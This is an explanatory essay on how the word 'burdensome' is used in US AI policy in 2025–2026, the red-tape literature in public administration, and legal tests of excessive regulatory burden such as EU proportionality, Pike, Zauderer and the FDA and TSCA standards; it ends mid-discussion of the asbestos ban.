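# Burdensome regulation and AI rules that scale with capability

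## The word "burdensome" in AI policy

"Burdensome regulation" is a political phrase for rules that cost too much to follow. In debates about AI, it usually refers to laws that require developers to assess the risks of their systems, publish safety plans or report accidents. In July 2025, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, a roadmap for federal policy toward the industry, and warned states that burdensome AI laws could lose them federal money.

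Under the plan, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations*, AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", and the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent", and the phrases that qualify them are just as unclear. For example, a legislator can't tell whether a bill is prudent without knowing how much restriction is undue, which the plan doesn't specify.

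The administration let agencies judge which state AI rules were burdensome. It asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, to have funding agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where a state's rules might make the money less effective. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* warned that such broad discretion would let agencies reward or penalize states as they saw fit. It cited a $100 million National Science Foundation grant for AI research as an example of funding that could be at risk.

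Supporters worried more about the number of state laws than about the wording. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said the plan would discourage "a patchwork of costly and confusing state AI regulations". A few weeks earlier, the Senate had dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing any such regulations. More than 140 groups, including unions and educators, wrote to Trump that the plan brought the moratorium back.

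### What the disputed laws cover

There are several kinds of state law. Colorado's concerned discrimination by algorithms that help decide on mortgages, school admissions and jobs. Others cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (the legal definitions differ). A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

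Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers might put a model in a copy of a company's network and count how often it breaks into the protected machines, or check whether its answers bring a novice closer to making a pathogen. A high score is evidence of what the model could do if misused, but it doesn't predict that anyone will misuse it.

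A company's safety framework is a document that states which safeguards a model needs if it scores high on a test of a given capability. For example, once a model passes a certain hacking test, the framework might commit the company to restricting who can use it and guarding its files more closely against theft.

Governments take an interest because if a model helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, most of the victims would be people who had never used it, and the developer would pay for only a fraction of the damage. The developer also knows much more than outsiders about what its model can do. Laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require developers of large advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026),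 an Associated Press story. Illinois legislators then passed a bill that added an independent audit of whether companies follow their own policies.

The federal government shares some of the worry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to their cybersecurity risks. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with him and voluntarily promised risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. The states have been more active. By July 2026, legislators in 46 of them had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

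### "Minimally burdensome" and "onerous"

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and called for action against "the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States" until Congress created that framework. It does not define "burdensome", "onerous" or "excessive".

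"Minimally burdensome" must mean the least burden for a given amount of protection, but nothing in the order indicates how much protection that is. Without a fixed amount of protection, the least burdensome rule would be no rule at all. Trump cannot have meant that, because in the same paragraph he asked for a framework that protects children, copyrights and communities.

Trump made three complaints about state laws. He argued that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. Only the first complaint is mainly about the money, time and delay that a rule imposes on those who must follow it. It is a serious point, and someone could measure how much a fifth state law adds to a company's expenses once it complies with four others. But Trump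 wrote that state-by-state regulation creates this patchwork "by definition", so the complaint applies equally to careless and careful state laws. It may justify a single national standard, though it cannot show which state laws are onerous.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that require models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Neither criterion measures burden. The department would have to list a law requiring a one-line disclosure that costs a company almost nothing if it violated the First Amendment, but could choose whether to list one requiring a very expensive audit that raised no constitutional problem.

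Lawyers could only guess which laws would be on the list, because the word "burdensome" does little to narrow down which ones qualify. Colorado's law was the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) added California's frontier-model law (SB 53), California's law on disclosing training data (AB 2013), New York's RAISE Act and a growing number of laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring. It said the department might name a handful of statutes or scores of them.

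The department missed its deadline and, as far as the public record shows, has not named any laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had neither completed nor announced an evaluation, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) found no public list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a review of the year dated November 29, does not include a list among the federal moves against state AI laws.

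The order's missing definitions are defensible, because many laws use vague standards. Colorado's own act required companies to use "reasonable care," a standard with no exact measure. But courts give such phrases meaning case by case and publish their reasons. The Commerce evaluation could have given "onerous" a meaning in a similar way.

Federal AI policy continued to use the word "burdensome" in 2026. On March 20, the White House released a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. The administration wanted Congress to preempt (override) state AI laws that did not fit its approach, and to legislate on children, intellectual property and free speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion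 of dangerous AI systems". In October, the Justice Department set up a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Its duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to a memorandum quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Congress has not enacted the framework, and its membership is about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections. One of the main House bills is already being revised to displace only the weaker state laws.

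### Lawsuits, broadband money and a memo to Utah

Trump's order attached two penalties to an AI law that conflicts with the minimal-burden policy: a federal lawsuit and the loss of federal funds.

The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. The department did not answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work under the order (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It argued on equal protection grounds, objecting that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional disparate effects on protected groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument would apply equally to a law with no compliance costs. Federal courts hear arguments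 about burden, chiefly burdens on interstate commerce, but Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint did not mention any interstate effects.

No court ruled on the Colorado suit before the state changed its law. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the public. According to EPIC, the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits influenced the change. The department has since backed xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

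The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. The states' construction plans leave about $21 billion, and states had expected to spend part of it on programs such as job training and telehealth. Under the order, a state with an "onerous" AI law cannot have these "non-deployment" funds. Other agencies must consider whether they can make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.

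So far this is only a threat. On September 3, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the federal agency in charge of the program still had to specify which states' AI laws would disqualify them. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) found that the guidance was still missing at the end of that month. New Hampshire alone is waiting for nearly $200 million. But every state is waiting, including those with no AI law to object to, so the delay is poor evidence that the label has cost any particular state money. The threat hasn't obviously deterred legislatures either. The policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them.

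In February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs also sent a one-page memo opposing HB 286, a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required developers of large frontier models to publish public safety and child protection plans, assess risks, report certain safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) reports that White House staff said they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", and that the memo contained no legal justification. The quoted sentence does not include the word "burdensome", a cost figure or a complaint about any specific duty in the bill.

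If HB 286 was "unfixable", the size of its cost was probably not the objection, since legislators can make a bill less costly by dropping a report, lengthening a deadline or exempting smaller firms. The bill also included child protection plans, although Trump had exempted child safety laws from the preemption he wanted his advisers to draft. By September he was signing an accord in which companies promised to do their own risk reviews. The White House may simply have objected to a state compelling such work. There are respectable arguments for that position, but the memo, at least as reported, did not include them.

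### Three things the word can mean

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and a large developer spends $300,000 a year to comply. Someone who calls the rule burdensome could be making any of three claims.

She may mean only that the rule has a compliance cost. It does, but so does nearly every rule that changes what people do. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the December order, uses this sense when it describes an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". If "burdensome" meant only "costly", the Action Plan's contrast between burdensome and prudent laws would fail, because prudent laws cost money too.

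She may mean that she opposes the rule. In that case no figure could prove her wrong, and she would still call the rule burdensome if the developer cut its spending to $3,000. Opposing a rule is legitimate, but the word then describes her attitude, which a state cannot satisfy by redesigning the law. Supporters of such rules use favorable words in the same way. When Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union criticized the Action Plan, he described the states at risk of losing money as ones that "adopt robust protections". He was talking about much the same laws, and he offered no more measurement than the White House had.

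Or she may mean that the rule is an excessive burden, either because complying with it costs more than its contribution to its purpose justifies or because a cheaper rule would achieve the same purpose. This is the only one of the three claims that could support a principled category. It can be true of some rules and false of others, and it can be tested against evidence.

Making the claim properly takes more work than using the word. The speaker has to name the rule's purpose, which for the reporting rule might be to let officials warn other companies before an accident repeats itself. The purpose that counts is the one the rule serves. In the December order the stated purpose is American dominance in AI, and measured against that alone any safety duty is pure loss. (Sociologists of bureaucracy use the narrower term "red tape" for rules that cost something and do nothing for their purpose.)

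She then needs a measure of the cost, such as $300,000 a year, though she would also want to know about staff hours, delayed releases and whether a ten-person company would pay as much as a giant. She also needs a comparison, since no sum is excessive on its own. She could compare the cost with the harm the reports prevent, or with the cost of a cheaper rule, say one with a 30-day deadline and a two-page form. The second comparison is usually easier because it doesn't require putting a price on a catastrophe. If the short form gives officials the same warnings in time to act, the longer one is excessive.

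Last, the test should give the same result on the same facts whether a developer's lawyer or a safety campaigner applies it. The order does not ensure this, because Commerce was to draw up its list in consultation with four of the president's own advisers, with no published test that a state could use to check their work.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether a rule meets this last condition, because how much they fear disasters affects whether they think $300,000 is a fair price for a slightly smaller chance of one. Some disputes about burden will therefore remain however much data is available. The word "burdensome" is still meaningful, because two people who state how much a given reduction in risk is worth to them can each check whether the rule meets the other's standard as well as their own. They may find that they disagree about the size of the risk rather than the value of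 reducing it.

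## When a rule counts as red tape

Scholars of public administration have studied pointless rules since the 1970s, mostly under the name of red tape. They usually write about city halls and welfare offices rather than technology companies, but they face the same problem that the AI Action Plan left open: people disagree about which rules are pointless.

In *Red Tape* (1977, new edition 2015), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to explain the disagreement. Governments usually write a rule because somebody needed something. According to Sa (2017), in *Research synthesis on red tape*, Kaufman thought that a procedure one person finds senseless may be another person's "sacred protection", and that the more a society cares about individual rights, the more procedures it needs. For example, if a city lets neighbors object to a new factory, it has to notify them, wait for their replies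 and hold a hearing, while the factory's owner loses months. Dwight Waldo had put it more briefly in 1946, writing that "one man's red tape is another man's system" (quoted in Feeney and Bozeman, *Stakeholder Red Tape*, 2009).

The factory example doesn't support the view that red tape is only a matter of perception, though some later researchers did define it as an impression that managers have of their rules. If the hearing protects the neighbors, it does so whether or not the owner cares, so he would be wrong to say that it does nothing, even if it does nothing for him.

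### Bozeman's definition

Most researchers start from the work of Barry Bozeman, who developed the first comprehensive theory of red tape. He defines red tape as a rule that remains in force and is a burden to comply with, but does not advance the legitimate purpose it was meant to serve.

The burden is whatever people actually spend on complying, so a rule that everyone has forgotten isn't red tape. A long rulebook isn't necessarily red tape either. Pérez (2022) explains in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* that Bozeman wanted to distinguish red tape from "formalization", meaning the rules and procedures an organization has, whether they do good or harm.

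Bozeman distinguishes rules that are "born bad", because they never had a legitimate purpose, from good rules "gone bad". Suppose a law makes AI developers test whether each new model can write a certain kind of malicious code, and a few years later every free model can write it. Developers still pay for the test, but officials no longer learn anything from the result, so the law has become red tape even though its text hasn't changed.

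Bozeman also distinguished organizational red tape from stakeholder red tape. A rule is organizational red tape if it contributes nothing to the objective for which the organization made it. A rule is stakeholder red tape if it serves no objective that a particular group values, so the same rule can be red tape for one group and not for another.

The distinction matters for AI because many of the disputed laws are meant to protect people outside the company. For example, a rule might require a developer to tell officials when criminals have used its model to break into a hospital's network. Other hospitals may benefit a lot from the warning, but a developer that cares only about its own sales gains nothing. For that developer, the rule is stakeholder red tape even if it works perfectly. When a company's lobbyist calls a rule red tape, a legislator should therefore ask whether the rule protects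 anyone else, even if it doesn't benefit the company.

### Rules that do some good at too high a price

Bozeman's definition turned out to be too strict, because rules with no benefit at all are hard to find. Many of the leading researchers agreed on this when they met at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2010. They wanted to count rules with a disproportionate burden as well, but did not settle how disproportionate it had to be. *Red tape* (2022), a journal article that redefines the term using production theory, describes the attempts to fix the definition.

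Bozeman proposed in 2012 that a rule is red tape for a stakeholder if the burden of implementing and complying with it outweighs what it contributes to what the stakeholder values. The article gives the counterexample of a university that makes students enroll in person when it could let them enroll online. A degree is worth more to the students than the trouble of the journey, so the rule isn't red tape under Bozeman's revised definition. Yet almost everyone would call it red tape, because the university could get the same result without the journey.

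The article therefore compares a rule with its alternatives. A rule is red tape, on this view, if it imposes a higher overall burden than is strictly necessary to achieve certain legitimate objectives and values, where values include such things as fairness and accountability. The overall burden covers both sides of the counter. Suppose officials spend *a* hours on a procedure at a cost of *p* dollars an hour, and the public spends *b* hours at *q* dollars an hour. The cheapest procedure is the one with the lowest value of

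*pa* + *qb*

among all the procedures that lead to the same result. A rule creates red tape when it forbids that procedure.

The comparison avoids putting a price on the result, but someone has to think of the alternatives, and an unimaginative assessor will miss some red tape. The method also takes the result as given, so a rule that only sets a target, such as "prevent the theft of model files", cannot be red tape in this sense, even if the target is not worth its cost.

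### Green tape and administrative burden

Leisha DeHart-Davis asked what effective rules have in common. Using a study of city employees, she developed a theory of "green tape" with five attributes. A rule is more likely to work if it is in writing, following it produces the intended effect, it controls people no more and no less than it needs to, officials apply it consistently, and the people it affects understand its purpose.

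Her point about control is similar to the search for a cheaper alternative, since she described over-control as "more constraint than necessary for achieving rule objectives". Consistency and understanding have more to do with whether people will cooperate. An incident-reporting law could require the right information at the lowest possible cost and still fail if officials enforced it only against companies they disliked.

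Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan study what they call administrative burden, the learning, psychological and compliance costs that people bear when they deal with government. A parent applying for food assistance has to find out that the program exists and gather pay slips, and may feel humiliated in the interview. A small AI company has learning costs too, if it must pay a lawyer to discover whether a law covers its model at all. None of these costs shows that a rule is bad, since a necessary rule can impose all of them. (The OECD uses the same phrase more narrowly, for the cost of supplying information that governments require, so two figures for "administrative burden" may not measure the same thing.)

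Scholars in this tradition also suspect that politicians create some burdens on purpose. In *The ontology, origin, and impact of divisive public sector rules*, Campbell, Pandey and Arnesen (2023) reviewed 164 sources and found that red tape researchers tend to trace bad rules to problems of organization and control, while those who study administrative burden often trace them to partisan motives. For example, a legislature that is afraid to abolish a benefit can make the application form so long that fewer people claim it. Even though the form achieves its hidden purpose, it is still red tape under Bozeman's definition, because secretly keeping eligible people out is not a legitimate purpose.

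### Three kinds of costly rule

Cost and contribution to purpose together give a simple classification of rules that are expensive to follow.

| Kind of rule | What would happen if a government repealed it and changed nothing else | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Costly and necessary, with no cheaper substitute | The harm would noticeably rise | Keep it |
| Costly and without effect | The harm would stay the same | Repeal it |
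| Costly and replaceable | The harm would rise, though a cheaper rule could prevent that | Replace it |

*Red tape* would apply the term "red tape" both to rules that have no effect and to rules that a cheaper version could replace. It is clearer to follow Bozeman and keep the term for rules without effect, and to call a replaceable rule an excessive burden. A replaceable rule still protects people until its replacement is in force. If a legislature repeals the rule because a cheaper version is possible but never passes that version, people lose the protection.

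The table does not show whether a necessary rule is worth its cost. An audit that costs $50 million a year and prevents $1 million of damage is also an excessive burden, even if there is no cheaper substitute. But an assessor can only see this by putting a value on the protection, a step that courts applying a proportionality test usually leave until last.

Suppose two governments each require a developer to report serious incidents, and each has its own form. After an incident, the developer's staff spend 100 hours finding out what happened and writing the first report, then 40 hours rearranging the same facts for the second. Whether those 40 hours are wasted depends on what the second government does with its report.

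If the first government must keep its reports confidential, the second can learn of the incident and warn its own power companies only by requiring a report itself, so its rule is necessary. But if the first government forwards every report the same day, and officials in the second file their own copy unread, the second report has no effect and is red tape. An unread report might still be useful if it made a company investigate its own accident, but here the company had already investigated to write the first report.

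The third case is probably the most likely. Officials in both places read the reports but could work from one common form. If the developer's time costs $150 an hour, the second form costs it $6,000 per incident. Officials might need ten extra hours to find what they want in a common form, which would cost $750 at $75 an hour. The separate form is then replaceable, because a common one would save $5,250 per incident. But if officials needed 100 extra hours, a common form would cost them $7,500, and keeping the second form would be cheaper.

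Someone applying the test should also consider the two duties together. If each government forwards its reports to the other, either duty looks useless as long as the other exists, but repealing both would leave the two governments with no reports. Only one of the duties is unnecessary. If the second form includes a question that the first omits, such as which cloud company hosted the model, that question may be worth keeping even if the other 30 are duplicates.

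### Whether people can apply the term

Researchers have mostly measured red tape by asking people how much of it they see, and the answers depend on many things besides the rules.

In the usual survey, managers rate the red tape in their organization from 0 to 10. The researchers define it for them as "burdensome administrative rules and procedures that have negative effects on the organization's effectiveness", so even the academic definition relies on the word "burdensome". In 2012 Mary Feeney ran an experiment that compared this question with three other versions. *Red tape* reports that the wording affected the ratings, which were highest when people saw no definition. Respondents apparently use the term more loosely than researchers do. According to Pérez, Feeney suggested dropping the phrase "red tape" from surveys because of its negative connotations and telling respondents which outcome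 to think about.

People also judge a rule by whether they got what they wanted. In *Beyond the rules* (2014), Kaufmann and Feeney ran a survey experiment with 81 participants, varying how burdensome a procedure was and whether it ended well for the person going through it. The outcome affected perceptions of red tape as much as the burden did.

That is a small sample, but Hansen and Halling (*Not Just the Rules*, 2026) found something similar in larger ones. They randomly varied demands and outcomes in an experiment with 1,624 people in Denmark, and analyzed roughly 4,000 German survey responses about real dealings with government. In both studies, people who got a favorable outcome reported less burden.

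A person's job also affects how much red tape they see. Feeney and Bozeman surveyed managers at a government agency and the private consultants who worked for it. The managers saw more red tape in their shared contracts than the consultants did, although Feeney and Bozeman had predicted the opposite because private firms are used to less of it. Politics may matter too. *The negative effect of red tape on procedural satisfaction*, an online experiment, found that red tape reduced satisfaction more among people with more conservative views. *Rationale and process transparency do not reduce perceived red tape*, a survey experiment, suggests that officials can't count on a good explanation to make a rule seem less like red tape.

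Most of the evidence on how much harm red tape does comes from the same kind of survey. *Red Tape, Organizational Performance, and Employee Outcomes* (George, Pandey and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of the available studies, found that red tape had a small to medium negative effect on both organizational performance and employees. Red tape that an organization imposed on itself did more harm than red tape imposed by outsiders. But *Pathology or Inconvenience?* (Blom, Borst and Voorn, 2021), a similar meta-analysis, concluded that red tape constrains organizations and alienates employees, while its effect on performance "seems negligible".

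The two teams may disagree partly because the underlying data are weak. When the same person rates both an organization's red tape and its performance, a bad mood can worsen both ratings and make them look related. Sa credits this criticism to Steven Kelman of Harvard. *Perceived Organizational Red Tape and Organizational Performance in Public Services* avoided the problem by comparing what staff at Danish upper secondary schools said about red tape with administrative data on the schools' performance. Schools where staff perceived more red tape did slightly worse, but principals' perceptions were unrelated to performance. These studies mostly cover public bodies, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much an AI law slows a private laboratory.

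The experiments do not prove that "red tape" and "burdensome" only express displeasure. People can apply "red tape" with a bias even though some uses of it are correct and others are mistaken. Similarly, football fans notice more handballs by the other team, but whether a defender touched the ball doesn't depend on who is watching.

Kaufmann and Feeney could detect the bias only because they had set the burden themselves and could separate its influence from that of the outcome. The burden also influenced participants' answers, so the label "red tape" expressed more than annoyance at losing. But they varied how burdensome a procedure was, not whether it served a purpose, so their result shows that people notice burdens but not that they can tell a useless rule from a necessary one.

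Some researchers define red tape as a subjective experience of burden, and would say no further test is needed. That definition suits a manager who wants to know why her staff are miserable. It is less useful to a legislature deciding which rules to change, because how people feel about a rule may not reflect whether it works.

When AI developers complain about a law, legislators should treat their timesheets and legal bills as good evidence of what it costs, since developers know their own costs better than anyone. Their opinion that the law is excessive is weaker evidence, because a law that restricts them is bad for them whatever it achieves. Legislators should be equally wary when a group that campaigned for the law says it costs companies very little.

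### Disputed purposes

Bozeman's definition depends on a rule's legitimate purpose, and people disagree about purposes at least as much as about costs. Campbell and colleagues use the term "divisive" for rules whose legitimacy or effectiveness is in dispute among the people they affect. Colorado's AI law was divisive in this sense because the Justice Department objected to how the state tried to prevent unintentional discrimination by algorithms. Someone who thinks the aim itself is illegitimate will see every dollar of compliance as waste, even if the law achieves what the state wanted. The supposedly factual question of whether a rule is red tape then seems to become the political question of whether one likes the rule.

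*Red tape* defines a purpose as legitimate if an organization or a political body has sanctioned it. An individual's own belief in the purpose isn't enough. An independent assessor should identify the purpose the way a judge works out what a legislature intended, or representatives of everyone affected could agree on it. The article acknowledges that some subjectivity will remain, but considers the result sound enough to decide whether to change a rule.

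This answers part of the objection well, because it separates two complaints that the word "burdensome" covers. A critic of the Colorado law could say that the state should not have tried to prevent unintentional discrimination. That argument is about the goal and needs no cost figures. Or he could say that the law did little to prevent discrimination, or that a cheaper law would have prevented as much. He can make that argument even if he rejects the goal.

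Many verdicts also stay the same whichever purpose one chooses. The duplicate incident form is wasteful whether the main goal is to prevent catastrophes, inform the public or build a strong AI industry. The verdict on an audit that delays a release by a month is more likely to depend on the purpose. An assessor can try each purpose that the parties defend and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the parties can fix the rule without first settling their dispute about purpose.

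The assessor still has to describe the rule's purpose at a sensible level of detail. A reporting rule succeeds automatically if its purpose is "to collect reports", and almost any rule contributes something to "public safety". A more useful description includes a harm and how the rule is supposed to reduce it. If the reports exist so that officials can warn other companies, the assessor can count how many warnings went out and how many came too late.

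Appealing to legislative intent is weakest when a government has endorsed several purposes without ranking them. Under Trump's December order, for example, a duty to test chatbots on teenagers might protect children but hinder American dominance in AI. An assessor who calls such a duty excessive has ranked the two goals herself and should say so.

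## Legal tests for an excessive burden

If a company sues over a rule, judges have to uphold it or strike it down, even when the evidence is thin and nobody agrees on the rule's purpose. So a legal test for excessive burden needs two parts. It has to state what to compare with the burden, and it has to settle who loses if the comparison is unclear. Lawyers say that the side which loses in that situation bears the burden of proof. (This has nothing to do with the burden of complying, although judges often use both senses on the same page.)

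### Proportionality in European law

European Union courts test whether rules are proportionate. In the 1980s, the European Community (now the EU) banned farmers from giving certain hormones to livestock. The standard statement of this test comes from a challenge to that ban by a group that included Fedesa, the federation of animal medicine companies.

In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the European Court of Justice set three conditions for banning an economic activity. The ban must be an appropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. It must be necessary, so if several measures would work, the legislature must choose "the least onerous". And its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

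Suppose a law requires AI developers to keep their model files on computers with no internet connection, to prevent theft. A judge would first consider whether the requirement prevents theft, then whether a less burdensome protection would work equally well, and only then whether preventing theft justifies the burden. If a less burdensome protection would work equally well, the judge can strike down the law without reaching the third question.

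The medicine companies challenged the hormone ban at all three steps. They argued that it was unenforceable and would create a black market, that officials could reassure consumers by giving them information, and that traders would lose a great deal of money. The judges rejected every argument. They held that agricultural policy was a matter for the legislature's political judgment, so they would annul the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The companies could not win just by pointing to a plausible, less burdensome measure.

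Critics have complained about this leniency since the 1990s. They say the court neglects the last step, weighing costs against aims, and leaves the legislature too much discretion, according to *Principle of Proportionality* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. The court took the same lenient approach in 1994, when Germany challenged the Community's rules on banana imports.

The court has been much stricter with national governments. In 1987 it ruled against Germany, which prohibited the sale of foreign beers under the name "Bier" unless they met German purity rules. Germany said the rule protected consumers from confusion, but the court held that labels could do this with less harm to trade. Germany had to justify the rule because it kept out imports from other member states. The availability of a milder option defeated Germany's rule but barely counted against the hormone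 ban. People were also more worried about hormones than about rice in beer, so the cases differ in more than who made the rule.

If a company challenged a duty in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the court would probably apply the lenient version of the test, because the EU's own legislature wrote the law.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

American courts have no general proportionality test for economic rules, but they do have one for state laws that hinder trade with other states. That test matters here because Trump's December order listed interstate commerce among the grounds for suing states over their AI laws, as Mondaq noted.

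In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Court added that judges should consider whether the state could serve its interest as well with less effect on interstate commerce. Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from there. Bruce Church, a grower, had been packing its melons 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant. The Court ruled for the company.

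The challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive, and the word "clearly" makes that harder. The word "putative" also helps the state, because it means the benefits are supposed ones. The relevant burden is on commerce between states, which is different from compliance cost. A law could cost a developer $50 million a year and still pass this test if it didn't hinder trade across state lines.

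In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all pork sold in California comes from other states, and the producers claimed that providing larger pens would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent. They lost 5 to 4, and the justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh such a law's burdens against its benefits at all.

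Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined on this point by two others, argued that no judge could compare the money farmers lost with Californians' moral interest in how pigs live. He quoted Antonin Scalia, who had compared such weighing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". But six justices thought courts could weigh the two. The producers lost because four justices found that they hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and a fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had but agreed with Gorsuch that courts couldn't do the weighing.

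Like the pork producers, an AI developer that sells one model nationwide may have to change it everywhere to satisfy one state. After *Ross*, that effect alone is unlikely to defeat a state law. If a case did reach the weighing stage, the court would have to compare the developer's costs with a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, which is at least as hard as comparing pork prices with the suffering of pigs.

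### "Unduly burdensome" disclosure

Many AI laws make companies publish information, so developers can also object that the state is forcing them to speak. The Supreme Court's main test for disclosures that businesses are required to make comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio required him to mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Court upheld the requirement.

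In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. But an "unjustified or unduly burdensome" requirement might violate the First Amendment by discouraging businesses from speaking.

The Supreme Court partly clarified what makes a disclosure rule "unduly burdensome" in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required unlicensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to state in their advertisements that they had no medical license. The notice was 29 words long, and in some counties the centers had to print it in as many as 13 languages. The majority found this unduly burdensome because a billboard with the two words "Choose Life" would have carried far more of the state's message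 than the center's own.

The 29-word notice cost little to print, but it was a burden because it drowned out the speaker's message. Judges therefore weigh a notice's interference with speech against the harm the notice prevents, and they require it to be no broader than reasonably necessary.

This test, unlike *Pike*, requires the state to prove its case. California lost partly because it had no evidence that women were mistaking the centers for licensed clinics, so the majority considered the harm "purely hypothetical". A state could have trouble meeting that requirement if it made developers publish plans for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. It could point to test results or near misses, but a court might not consider them enough evidence.

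*Zauderer* is also hard to apply to disclosures that are neither simple facts nor plainly opinions. Unlike the date of a safety test, a company's estimate of how likely its model is to help someone make a weapon is partly a judgment. If a court called that estimate controversial, the state would probably have to meet a stricter legal test.

### The FDA's definition for medical devices

In 1997, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider the least burdensome way for manufacturers to show that a medical device works. In 2019 guidance, the agency defined "least burdensome" as "the minimum amount of information necessary to adequately address a relevant regulatory question", obtained in the most efficient manner and at the right time.

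Suppose a manufacturer changes the plastic in a catheter, and the FDA wants to know whether the new tube might crack. If bending it 10,000 times in a laboratory would answer the question, requiring a trial on 300 patients would be excessive.

The definition of "least burdensome" works because a separate standard sets the amount of protection. A manufacturer must still give reasonable assurance that its medical device is safe and effective, and Congress specified that the least burdensome provisions do not change this standard for approval. Executive Order 14365 sets a "minimally burdensome" policy for AI without any such standard.

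The manufacturer has to prove that the device is safe, while FDA staff are expected to explain why they need the information they request. This division is sensible because the manufacturer knows its product and the staff know what they are looking for. But the staff also decide which questions are relevant, so an overcautious reviewer can keep finding new ones. The definition also doesn't help anyone judge whether the standard for approval is too strict. For AI, the definition would work best where officials already know which test answers their question, but researchers still disagree about which tests to use for many dangerous capabilities.

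### The asbestos ban

American law once used "least burdensome" as a limit on safety rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act against any chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, and to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The act's list of possible requirements included a total ban, limits on quantity, warning labels, record-keeping and notices to customers.

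In 1979 the EPA began work on asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Ten years later it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. Discounting future lives, as economists discount future money, lowers the number saved to 148. The ban would therefore have cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

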